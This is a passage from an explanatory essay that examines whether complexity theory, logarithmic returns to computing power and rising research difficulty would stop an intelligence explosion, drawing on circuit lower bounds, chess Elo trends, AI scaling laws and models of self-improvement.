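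## Which limits are proven, and how much better algorithms could get

An agent that cannot replace a hard problem with an easier one may still find a faster way to solve it. Lower bounds limit how much faster, and theorists have proved few of them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that some hardness claims rest on open conjectures that could be false. Branwen ranks this among the least practical ways around a complexity barrier.

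### More time solves more problems

The most important limit proven without relying on a conjecture is the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that it could not solve before. On the standard theoretical machine, raising the time limit from f(n) to g(n) makes more problems solvable if g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n). So some problems take more than n² steps but no more than n³, and some that can be solved in 2ⁿ steps have no polynomial-time algorithm.

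The proof uses a task designed so that no fast program can perform it. The input is the text of a program, n symbols long. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to g(n) steps, then answer no if the program answered yes within that limit, and yes otherwise. Suppose a program Q performs this task in only f(n) steps. When Q is given its own text, it finishes within the limit, so the correct answer is the opposite of Q's answer, and Q fails the task. The extra factor of log f(n) accounts for the extra time needed to run one program inside another.

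That task has no practical use, but the theorem also applies to more familiar problems, such as chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to turn any exponential-time computation into a chess position on an n × n board, so that White can force a win exactly when the computation's answer is yes. The board is only polynomially larger than the original input. A polynomial-time method for chess on n × n boards would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

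The proof that solving chess on an n×n board takes exponential time leaves out the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, no game can last longer than a polynomial number of moves, so the problem is in PSPACE. No one has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs more than polynomial time.

### How little is proven about NP

Nobody knows how to encode every exponential-time computation in an NP problem, so the same argument doesn't work for NP. Theorists have mostly studied *circuits* instead. A circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one, and each input length has its own circuit. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be turned into circuits with polynomially many gates. Proving that the circuits for one NP problem must grow faster than any polynomial would therefore prove P ≠ NP. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023)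 describes proving such a bound for an explicit function as the biggest challenge in the area.

Hard functions are known to be common. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that there are far more functions of n bits than small circuits, so almost all functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates. For n = 100, that is about 10²⁸ gates. But his proof doesn't give an example of one.

For functions that theorists can write down explicitly, the proven lower bounds on circuit size are tiny. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, proved that a certain function of n input bits needs about 3.1n gates, or roughly 310 for n = 100. The previous record was slightly above 3n, and the 3n record before it had stood for over thirty years. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, still called 3.1n the state of the art in April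 2026.

The figure has since risen quickly by the field's standards. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 3.5n. By November, Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, cited the same pair for a bound of about 4n. But the function in question is in P, so theorists define it as easy.

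For 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables in each condition, the proven bound is lower still. Yianni and Allahyar raised it from n − 1 gates to about 2.43n, where n is the number of bits in the formula's description. The old bound reflects little more than the fact that a circuit has to read its whole input. Li and Yang noted that nobody could rule out the possibility that every problem in NP can be solved by circuits of 10n gates, and a bound of 4n still leaves that possibility open.

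These records come from a method called gate elimination. Parity, for example, is a function that is 1 when an odd number of its n inputs are 1. Fixing one input makes at least one gate unnecessary, and the answer still depends on the last input after the other n − 1 have been fixed, so the circuit must have had at least n − 1 gates. To get a better bound, theorists look for functions where each step removes more gates. But the method examines only a few neighbouring gates at a time, and *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) notes that it cannot prove even a 5n lower bound.

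Weaker kinds of circuit are easier to analyse. Circuits without NOT gates, for instance, need exponentially many gates to detect whether a network contains a large group of points that are all linked to one another. Real computers have NOT gates, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

### Three barriers to stronger proofs

Theorists have also found three barriers that explain why some of their methods fail. Each barrier blocks a broad class of arguments.

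The oldest barrier is *relativization*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works if every program can consult the same oracle, because it relies only on running programs, not on examining how they work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The second oracle works like a lock with 2ⁿ possible passwords. Checking a suggested password takes one question, but finding the right one may take 2ⁿ. A proof that works with every oracle would have to reach the same conclusion in both cases, so it cannot settle P versus NP.

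Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the *natural proofs* barrier in 1994. To show that a problem needs large circuits, a theorist typically looks for a property that no function with small circuits has. The properties people find tend to be common among random functions and quick to test from a function's full table of 2ⁿ values, which makes the proof "natural". But such a test could distinguish random functions from *pseudorandom* ones, which have small circuits but are supposed to look random to any efficient test. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions, so if strong enough one-way functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates.

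Around 1990 theorists got past relativization on some other questions by turning logical formulas into polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A formula makes sense only when its variables are 0 or 1, but a polynomial also has values at other numbers, and checking these can expose a false claim about the formula. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique isn't enough to settle P versus NP. They let programs consult a polynomial version of the oracle as well as the oracle itself, and found that P and NP could still be either equal or different, depending on the oracle. They called this barrier *algebrization*.

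A successful proof would have to avoid all three barriers. But these barriers limit methods of proof and are not evidence that fast algorithms for NP-complete problems exist.

### A surprise about memory

In 2025 a better algorithm overturned a common belief about what computers cannot do. A program that runs for t steps can use up to about t cells of memory. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that the same computation needs only about t/log t cells, the best general result for fifty years. Williams (2025) reduced the bound to about √(t log t) in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is 25 billion cells and the new one is about 6 million.

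Ryan Williams divides the t-step computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier ones, so the final result is the root of a tree of dependencies up to about t/b levels high. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way takes about b bits of memory per level, or t bits in total, which saves nothing. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that reuses the same memory and needs only about b + (t/b) log b bits. Setting b to about √(t log t) balances the two terms, so the total memory is also about √(t log t) bits. The program takes longer, because it repeatedly recomputes blocks instead of storing their results.

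Williams called the result very surprising. He wrote that people seem to have believed for decades that no general method could reduce the memory even to t^0.99. Some well-known theorists had proved other results by assuming this was impossible.

The new method also gave Williams a lower bound. Memory has a hierarchy theorem too, so some problems that can be solved with n cells cannot be solved with many fewer. If a program could solve such a problem in n^1.9 steps, Williams's method would solve it with only about n^0.95 cells, which is too few. The problem must therefore take at least close to n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require proving such a bound for every power of n, not just the square.

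### Better exponential algorithms

Even if P ≠ NP, some exponential algorithms are much faster than others. For 3-SAT, where n is now the number of variables, trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ steps. Each condition involves three variables, and seven of their eight possible combinations of values satisfy it. A simple improvement is to pick a condition, try only those seven, and repeat this for the remaining variables, which gives at most 7^(n/3) cases, or about 1.91ⁿ.

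Uwe Schöning found a much better method in 1999. The program starts with random values and looks for a condition that fails. At least one of that condition's three variables must have the wrong value, so the program picks one of the three at random and switches it. If it hasn't found a solution after about 3n switches, it starts again with new random values. Each variable has a ½ chance of starting out wrong, and each wrong one roughly halves the chance of reaching the solution. One attempt therefore succeeds with a probability of about (½ + ½ × ½)ⁿ = (¾)ⁿ, so the program needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts.

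The best known algorithms take about 1.31ⁿ steps. Here is how many variables each method could handle in 13 days at a billion steps a second, ignoring polynomial factors:

| Steps needed | Largest number of variables |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 50 |
| 1.91ⁿ | 53 |
| 1.33ⁿ | 120 |
| 1.31ⁿ | 128 |

Lowering the base from 2 to 1.31 increases the number of variables a search can handle by a factor of ln 2/ln 1.31, or about 2.6, whatever the computing budget. To go from 50 variables to 128 with faster hardware alone, brute-force search would need a machine about 3 × 10²³ times as fast. With the lower base, the Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's limit could handle about 790 variables instead of 307.

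The travelling salesman problem has a similar but less encouraging history. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Karp, found an algorithm that takes about n²2ⁿ steps. It stores only the shortest route for each set of cities and each possible last stop. At a billion steps a second, it takes about 21 seconds for 25 cities, while listing every tour would take ten million years. In the more than sixty years since, nobody has reduced the 2 in 2ⁿ to a smaller number for the general problem on an ordinary computer.

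Many theorists believe the *exponential time hypothesis*, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least cⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 1, but it doesn't specify c. If the best possible algorithm took 1.01ⁿ steps, the budget in the table would be enough for about 3,500 variables.

### How fast algorithms have improved

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT measured how often people find better algorithms. They used textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, where a family is the set of algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem. They calculated how many steps each algorithm would need at several instance sizes, using its worst-case formula and ignoring constant factors.

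About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and 14 per cent had improved enough to transform what people could use them for. The median family improved by 6 per cent a year for problems of size 1,000, 15 per cent for size one million and 28 per cent for size one billion, because making running time grow more slowly with problem size saves more on larger problems. At size one million, 30 per cent of the families had improved faster than computer hardware.

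Progress on an algorithm can stop because nobody can find a better one or because no better one exists. For sorting by comparisons, there is a proven limit. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. No method can therefore guarantee to sort a hundred names with fewer than 525 comparisons, the smallest k for which 2ᵏ exceeds the number of possible orders. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than 573. For most NP-hard problems, the minimum running time anyone has proven is far below that of the best known algorithm, so a long period without improvement doesn't show whether a better algorithm exists.

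Progress in AI training is harder to measure because training has no exact answer to reach. Researchers instead estimate how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same score. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimated from language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the required computation had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would reduce the computation by a factor of about 380, and halving every 5 months would reduce it by a factor of about 17 million. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is equivalent to halving the computation every six months and falls within that range.

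In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a factor of 10, and other published improvements added less than another factor of 10. They could account for a factor of 6,930 only by including gains that grow with scale. Most of this came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage increases with the amount of computation. Small models gained far less from the same ideas than large ones did, so there is no single rate of algorithmic progress.

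### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems now find algorithms too. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to write programs and repeatedly revises the ones that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on a new problem every day or two for a few months and made progress on dozens of them.

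AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Programmers can multiply larger matrices by dividing them into 4 × 4 arrangements of blocks, dividing the blocks in the same way, and so on. Matrices with 65,536 rows have eight levels of division, and the new method multiplies them with about 15 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In big-O terms, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, which is impractical, already had a much lower growth rate.

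DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to make a piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, and reported that this cut total training time by 1 per cent. These savings are useful, but far smaller than those from lowering the base of an exponential running time.

An AI system may also find proofs that no better algorithm exists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, covers problems on which, according to the company, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One set of results gives new lower bounds for circuits that use addition and multiplication to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For general circuits of this kind, the best bounds for explicit polynomials had remained at about n log n for decades. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi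 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model also wrote a version of each argument in Lean.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), counted the circuit lower bounds among the results whose importance he felt "in my bones". A machine might one day prove P ≠ NP, which Dean and Naibo give as an example of an open question. Progress in AI could therefore strengthen the critics' premises as well as weaken them.

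### How much decades of failure prove

The gap between a proven lower bound of 2.43n gates and an algorithm that takes exponential time does not show that a better algorithm exists. Shannon's argument shows that almost every function is hard, though nobody can prove this for a particular function. 3-SAT may be one of these hard functions.

The evidence that the problem is hard is that people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. How much this counts depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed, which nobody knows even roughly. Suppose someone initially gives a fast algorithm a 50 per cent chance of existing. If decades of work would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the failure lowers the probability that it exists to 9 per cent. If the work would have had only a 20 per cent chance, the probability falls to 44 per cent.

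The search for a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems has been unusually broad, because people working on scheduling, chip design and logic have all in effect been looking for the same one. But Williams's result shows that experts can agree for decades that something is impossible and be wrong. Human failure is also weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would find, since it might try approaches that no person has thought of.

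The critics can therefore reasonably assume that P ≠ NP, but they can't infer from it how large an instance a superintelligence could solve. Better algorithms might increase that size more than any amount of hardware could. But algorithms would have to improve a great deal to make every large instance manageable. With a running time of 1.31ⁿ, a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables could still take about 10¹¹⁷ steps in the worst case.

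## What logarithmic returns to computing power mean

In January 2018 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used measurements instead of theorems to argue against an intelligence explosion. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he showed that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like playing chess, he argued, then even exponentially better designers would make only roughly linear progress, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

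Felten's graph is an example of *logarithmic returns*, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds only a fixed amount to the measured output. Exhaustive search has the same pattern, because doubling the budget for a search that takes 2ⁿ steps raises the largest n it can handle by one.

People disagree about what the steady improvement of chess programs means, but few dispute the record itself. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list improved at a nearly constant rate from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress and came partly from faster test computers.

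### What a chess rating measures

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The ratio of the two players' expected scores is then 10^(d/400), which is simply the odds of winning if there are no draws:

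| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord points out that Elo is therefore the logarithm of a more basic measure, strength, where the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Felten estimates that the best programs gained about 50 points a year. This linear gain in Elo is exponential growth in strength, at 33 per cent a year. Over thirty years, the rating rises by 1,500 points and strength grows by a factor of about 5,600.

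Felten had already heard this objection from readers. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he accepted that a scale made by exponentiating Elo would predict exactly the same results. He still thought Elo was the natural measure of skill, because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. But these reasons only show that equal Elo steps are convenient for ranking people. Felten wanted to draw a conclusion about machines that design machines, and nobody knows whether equal steps in Elo correspond to equal steps in the ability to design machines.

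One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only rank players, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the share of images a recognition program gets wrong. But even an error rate can be read in two ways. When it falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, accuracy rises by one percentage point, while the number of images the program processes between mistakes doubles.

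### What more computing power bought in chess

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

In chess, the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of winning by about four. Measured by these odds, returns still diminish, but they are no longer logarithmic. Strength grows roughly as the 0.6th power of computing power, so a thousand times the computing power multiplies the odds by about 65.

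Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings. This probably overstates hardware's effect, because hardware and software improved over the same decades and their effects are hard to separate. They cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994.

Progress in chess also has a ceiling, whichever scale is used. Felten considered a program that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its moves in 50-move games. It plays about half of its games perfectly, so it would score at least 25 per cent even against a perfect opponent, which puts it within about 200 points of perfection. Ken Regan's research suggested that perfect play would be rated around 3600, and the best programs at the time were already at 3400 to 3500. Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.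 They would do so because chess has a best move in every position, so the plateau would be little evidence about tasks with more room for improvement.

### Carlsen against a 2016 program

Branwen's example of a 2016 chess program, Komodo, that would almost always beat Magnus Carlsen over five games relies on the Elo formula. Komodo was rated 3358, and Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The 476-point gap gives Komodo odds of about 15.5 to 1, or an expected score of 0.94 per game, which Branwen treats as its chance of winning. On that assumption, Komodo has about a 73.4 per cent chance of winning all five games, a 23.4 per cent chance of winning four and a 3.0 per cent chance of winning three, so its chance of winning at least three is 99.8 per cent.

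This calculation ignores draws, which are common in top-level chess. An expected score of 0.94 could also mean 88 wins, 12 draws and no losses in every hundred games. The program would then win fewer games than Branwen assumes, but it would be more likely to win the match on points. It would fail only if it drew all five games, a chance of about 1 in 40,000. If the match instead required three outright wins, the program's chance would fall to about 98.6 per cent. The rating gap is also uncertain, because Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, while chess programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other.

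At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a gap of 476 points corresponds to about 90 times as much. So even with logarithmic returns, an affordable increase was enough to turn an even contest into a near-certain win.

Despite logarithmic returns, chess programs also improved past the human record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range at about 800 Elo for a beginner to 2882 for Carlsen. Programs took about 49 years to cross that range, then kept improving for another 11 years up to the best performance at the time.

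### The curves for current AI

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported *scaling laws* for language models, which are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Ord discussed them in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). On OpenAI's graph, halving the loss took about a million times as much computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. A complexity theorist would classify this growth as polynomial and therefore efficient, but it is very expensive in practice.

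The laws still encouraged companies to build larger models, because computing budgets could still grow a lot. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training computation as GPT-2, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each model was clearly better than the last.

Newer models also improve through reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems and are rewarded for correct answers, and through more *inference*, the computation a model does each time somebody uses it. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published graphs of how each affected the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. According to Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going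 from 20 to 80 per cent by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the computation.

Both graphs look like steady progress because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord notes that running a model many times and keeping its best answer produces a similar line, so the shape alone can't show whether a reasoning model does better than brute force. A better method might give a steeper line, as alpha-beta pruning did for game-playing programs, or let the score level off at a higher value.

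A percentage score also becomes less informative as it approaches 100. Epoch AI avoids this by combining many tests into its Capabilities Index. The index resembles Elo ratings, with tests in place of opponents, so gaining a fixed number of points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *The Scaling Paradox* cites earlier Epoch estimates that training computation was quadrupling each year, while better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to a third. Together, these are equivalent to multiplying computation by twelve each year. If both rates still hold, gaining 14 or 15 points takes roughly that much more computation.

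METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1* gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, although a later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 has about 126 points and GPT-5 has 150. The same progress is therefore a gain of about 24 points on that index and a 50-fold to 60-fold increase in time horizon. Recent estimates suggest that the time horizon doubles about every four months, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

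Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Small gains in accuracy per step can lengthen that time greatly. Sinha and colleagues calculate how accurate each step must be for the length of a task to keep doubling. If the task starts at one step and doubles five times, the required accuracy rises from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98 per cent. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, while the length of the task grows exponentially.

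This scale can exaggerate progress, just as percentages can hide it. Ord observes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test. Such a model could still be unable to learn from experience or come up with new ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems.

### Choosing a scale by its effects

The right measure of AI capability depends on the question. We need the odds of winning to judge whether a program will beat the world champion, and the time horizon to decide whether to give an AI a three-hour programming job. For questions about how AI will affect the world, the best test of a scale is whether equal steps on it have roughly equal effects.

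Felten also appealed to effects, writing that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence, because each doubling brought only a small improvement in things people care about, such as health. When a reader asked why near-perfect chess machines didn't count as an explosion, he answered that having more of them would make very little difference to human life. This is a good answer about chess, but only because chess matters so little outside the game. The same lead in designing weapons or running companies would have much larger effects.

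Some useful tasks seem to follow Felten's pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power made three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate. In oil exploration, the same increase was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in BP's drilling success rate, although with computing power held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year. An onshore well costs millions of dollars, so the gain was valuable, but a success rate can't rise by 43 points more than twice.

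When each tenfold increase in computation has the same value, buying more soon costs more than it is worth. Suppose each increase is worth $5 million to a company that now spends $10,000 on computation. The next two increases cost an extra $90,000 and $900,000, well below their value. The third costs an extra $9 million, so the company would lose money on it. If its gains grew in proportion to its spending, the company would not have this reason to stop.

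OpenAI has suggested that its gains do grow this way. It published graphs in which its computing power and its revenue both roughly tripled each year, and argued that computing power leads to better models, more customers and more revenue. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord replied that he believed the numbers but not the explanation. He thought it more likely that growing revenue let the company buy more computing power. The graphs fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require knowing how much revenue would have changed if the company had bought more or less computing power in the same year.

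### The dispute over inference costs

A company pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. If better performance requires ever more inference, an AI system might be able to do a job but cost too much to use.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to measure this from a METR graph. He divided the cost of each task by the time a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human programmer's $120. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but they cost much more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of one and a half hours.

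Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending on inference, and that practical use will fall further and further behind it. He called the evidence moderate. It came from a small number of models, and he suspected that the graph overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference can be expensive at first but argues that the cost then falls, because smaller models come to match larger ones, models reach answers in fewer steps, and chips get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or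 about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold fall each year.

Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000 for reinforcement learning. Ord read it off a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and a better training method can make the line much steeper. But Epoch's own estimate has weaknesses. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on the tests used to measure costs and can be less dependable elsewhere, and very small models may never be able to do some tasks.

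Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A longer task takes more computation, just as a person charges more for eight hours' work than for one. Rising costs are a warning sign only if they rise faster than the human cost of the same task. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but his graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. They don't refute Ord, who had also divided costs by human time and still found a weak upward trend.

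An earlier case favours Epoch. In late 2024, o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, at a cost of about $3,000 a task, compared with about $3 for a person. Ord assumed costs would fall fourfold a year, so closing the gap would take about five years. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98 per cent by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. Costs fell far faster than Ord expected, though this is only one test, and a popular one that developers had good reason to work on.

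Ord and Epoch could both be right about the general trend, because Ord mainly describes what the newest abilities cost when they first appear, and Epoch describes what the same abilities cost later. If an AI system costs ten times as much as a person at first, and its cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year, it becomes competitive after 12 to 17 months. High inference costs would then delay the use of new abilities by a year or two, and give an advantage to whoever could afford them sooner.

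### When resources stop multiplying

Felten's objection still has force as a claim about resources. If each step of progress takes ten times as much computation as the last, steady progress requires exponential growth in computation, and the supply of money, chips and electricity can't grow exponentially forever.

If training computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If spending stops growing and companies gain only from cheaper hardware, which Ord estimates gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years. Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. If they kept reducing the computation needed by a factor of three a year, an effective tenfold increase would take about 19 months after spending stopped growing, up from about 11 before.

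Reinforcement learning may reach its limits sooner. It began as a tiny share of training costs, so companies could expand it greatly without spending much more overall. Ord estimated that by October 2025 it had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He calculated that for xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, this would mean replacing each chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

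Ord expects all this to slow AI progress rather than halt it. In Tremlett and Ord, he estimates that growing computation will contribute roughly half as much to progress as it has so far, and he expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He also allows that a new way of using computation could take over when the current ones run out, as successive chip technologies did for Moore's law. It is too early to check his forecast. In September 2026, Epoch's index was still rising at about the same rate as in the previous two years.

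## Is designing a better AI itself an intractable search?

So far people have done most AI research, and companies have kept progress going by spending more on computing power. An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to do the research themselves, with each generation working faster than the last. The critics' second argument is that progress would stall even then, because designing a better AI is a search that gets harder at every step.

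AI design contains some NP-hard problems. One is placing the blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are as short as possible. Another is fitting a running neural network's intermediate results into the smallest possible memory, given that two results needed at the same time can't share an address.

But engineers don't need the best placement. A chip whose wires are 2 per cent too long still works, and heuristics routinely find such layouts. To show that self-improvement would stall, the critics need a claim about the whole task of making AI more capable.

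### From difficulty to growth

That claim can be expressed as a *difficulty function*, D(A), the total research effort needed to reach capability A. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and define capability as the amount of research a system does per year. A system with twice the capability then adds effort twice as fast.

In a short time dt, a system of capability A adds A·dt of effort. Raising capability by a small amount dA costs D′(A)·dA, where D′ is the slope of the difficulty function. Setting the two equal gives the growth rate:

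dA/dt = A/D′(A)

If D(A) = A, the slope is 1 and capability grows at the rate A, which is exponential growth. If D(A) = A², the slope is 2A, so capability grows at a constant rate of ½. If D(A) = A³, the rate is 1/(3A), which falls as capability rises. If D(A) = e^A, the rate is A/e^A, which falls much faster.

Here is how long growth would take from a capability of 1, if the first doubling takes a year in every case:

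| Difficulty function | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| A | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | exponential |
| A² | 9 years | 99 years | linear |
| A³ | 33 years | 3,300 years | like √t |
| e^A | 810 years | 9 × 10⁴⁰ years | roughly like log t |

None of these curves has a ceiling, because the systems never stop working and their total effort eventually passes any finite amount. With e^A, though, reaching a capability of 100 takes so long that the lack of a ceiling hardly matters.

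Exponential growth isn't necessarily an explosion either. Felten's example is a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which takes about 70 years to double.

### Where Naam's ceiling comes from

In 2014 Naam based his difficulty function on the quadratic approximations in his chemistry example. He wrote that if designing intelligence is also an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The 70 per cent is √2 ÷ 2, or about 0.71.

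Naam's original figure can't be right, because it makes the new AI only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, which had already built one twice as intelligent as itself. In an online discussion, ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others asked why a cleverer designer should get worse results, and one of them reported that Naam had admitted dividing by √2 where he should have multiplied. In Naam's corrected post, the AI designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, that successor achieves a further 19 per cent, and the total gain levels off at one doubling.

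The corrected figures still have a ceiling, which a difficulty function of A² alone doesn't produce. They fit a model that also assumes every generation gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. Suppose the team has an intelligence of 1. Building an AI of intelligence 2 takes 2² = 4 units of work, so the team needs four units of time. In the same time, that AI does 8 units of work and builds a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. An AI of intelligence 4 would do 16 units of work, which is just enough to build another AI of intelligence 4, so progress stops there.

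Real engineers keep the code, data and results that earlier engineers produced. If each AI adds to the earlier work instead of repeating it, the ceiling disappears:

| Generation | Starting from scratch | Adding to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 |

In a follow-up post, Naam described a spreadsheet in which his reader Paul Baumbart had tried other difficulty functions. Improvement converged for nearly every function that rose faster than linearly, and Naam concluded that there would be no runaway. But the limit can still be high. If every generation starts from scratch and the difficulty function is Aᵏ, the limit is 2^(k/(k − 1)), which is 4 for A² and 8 for A^1.5, but about 2,000 for A^1.1. The important question is how far above human intelligence improvement ends, because Good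 never claimed that it would continue forever, as Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

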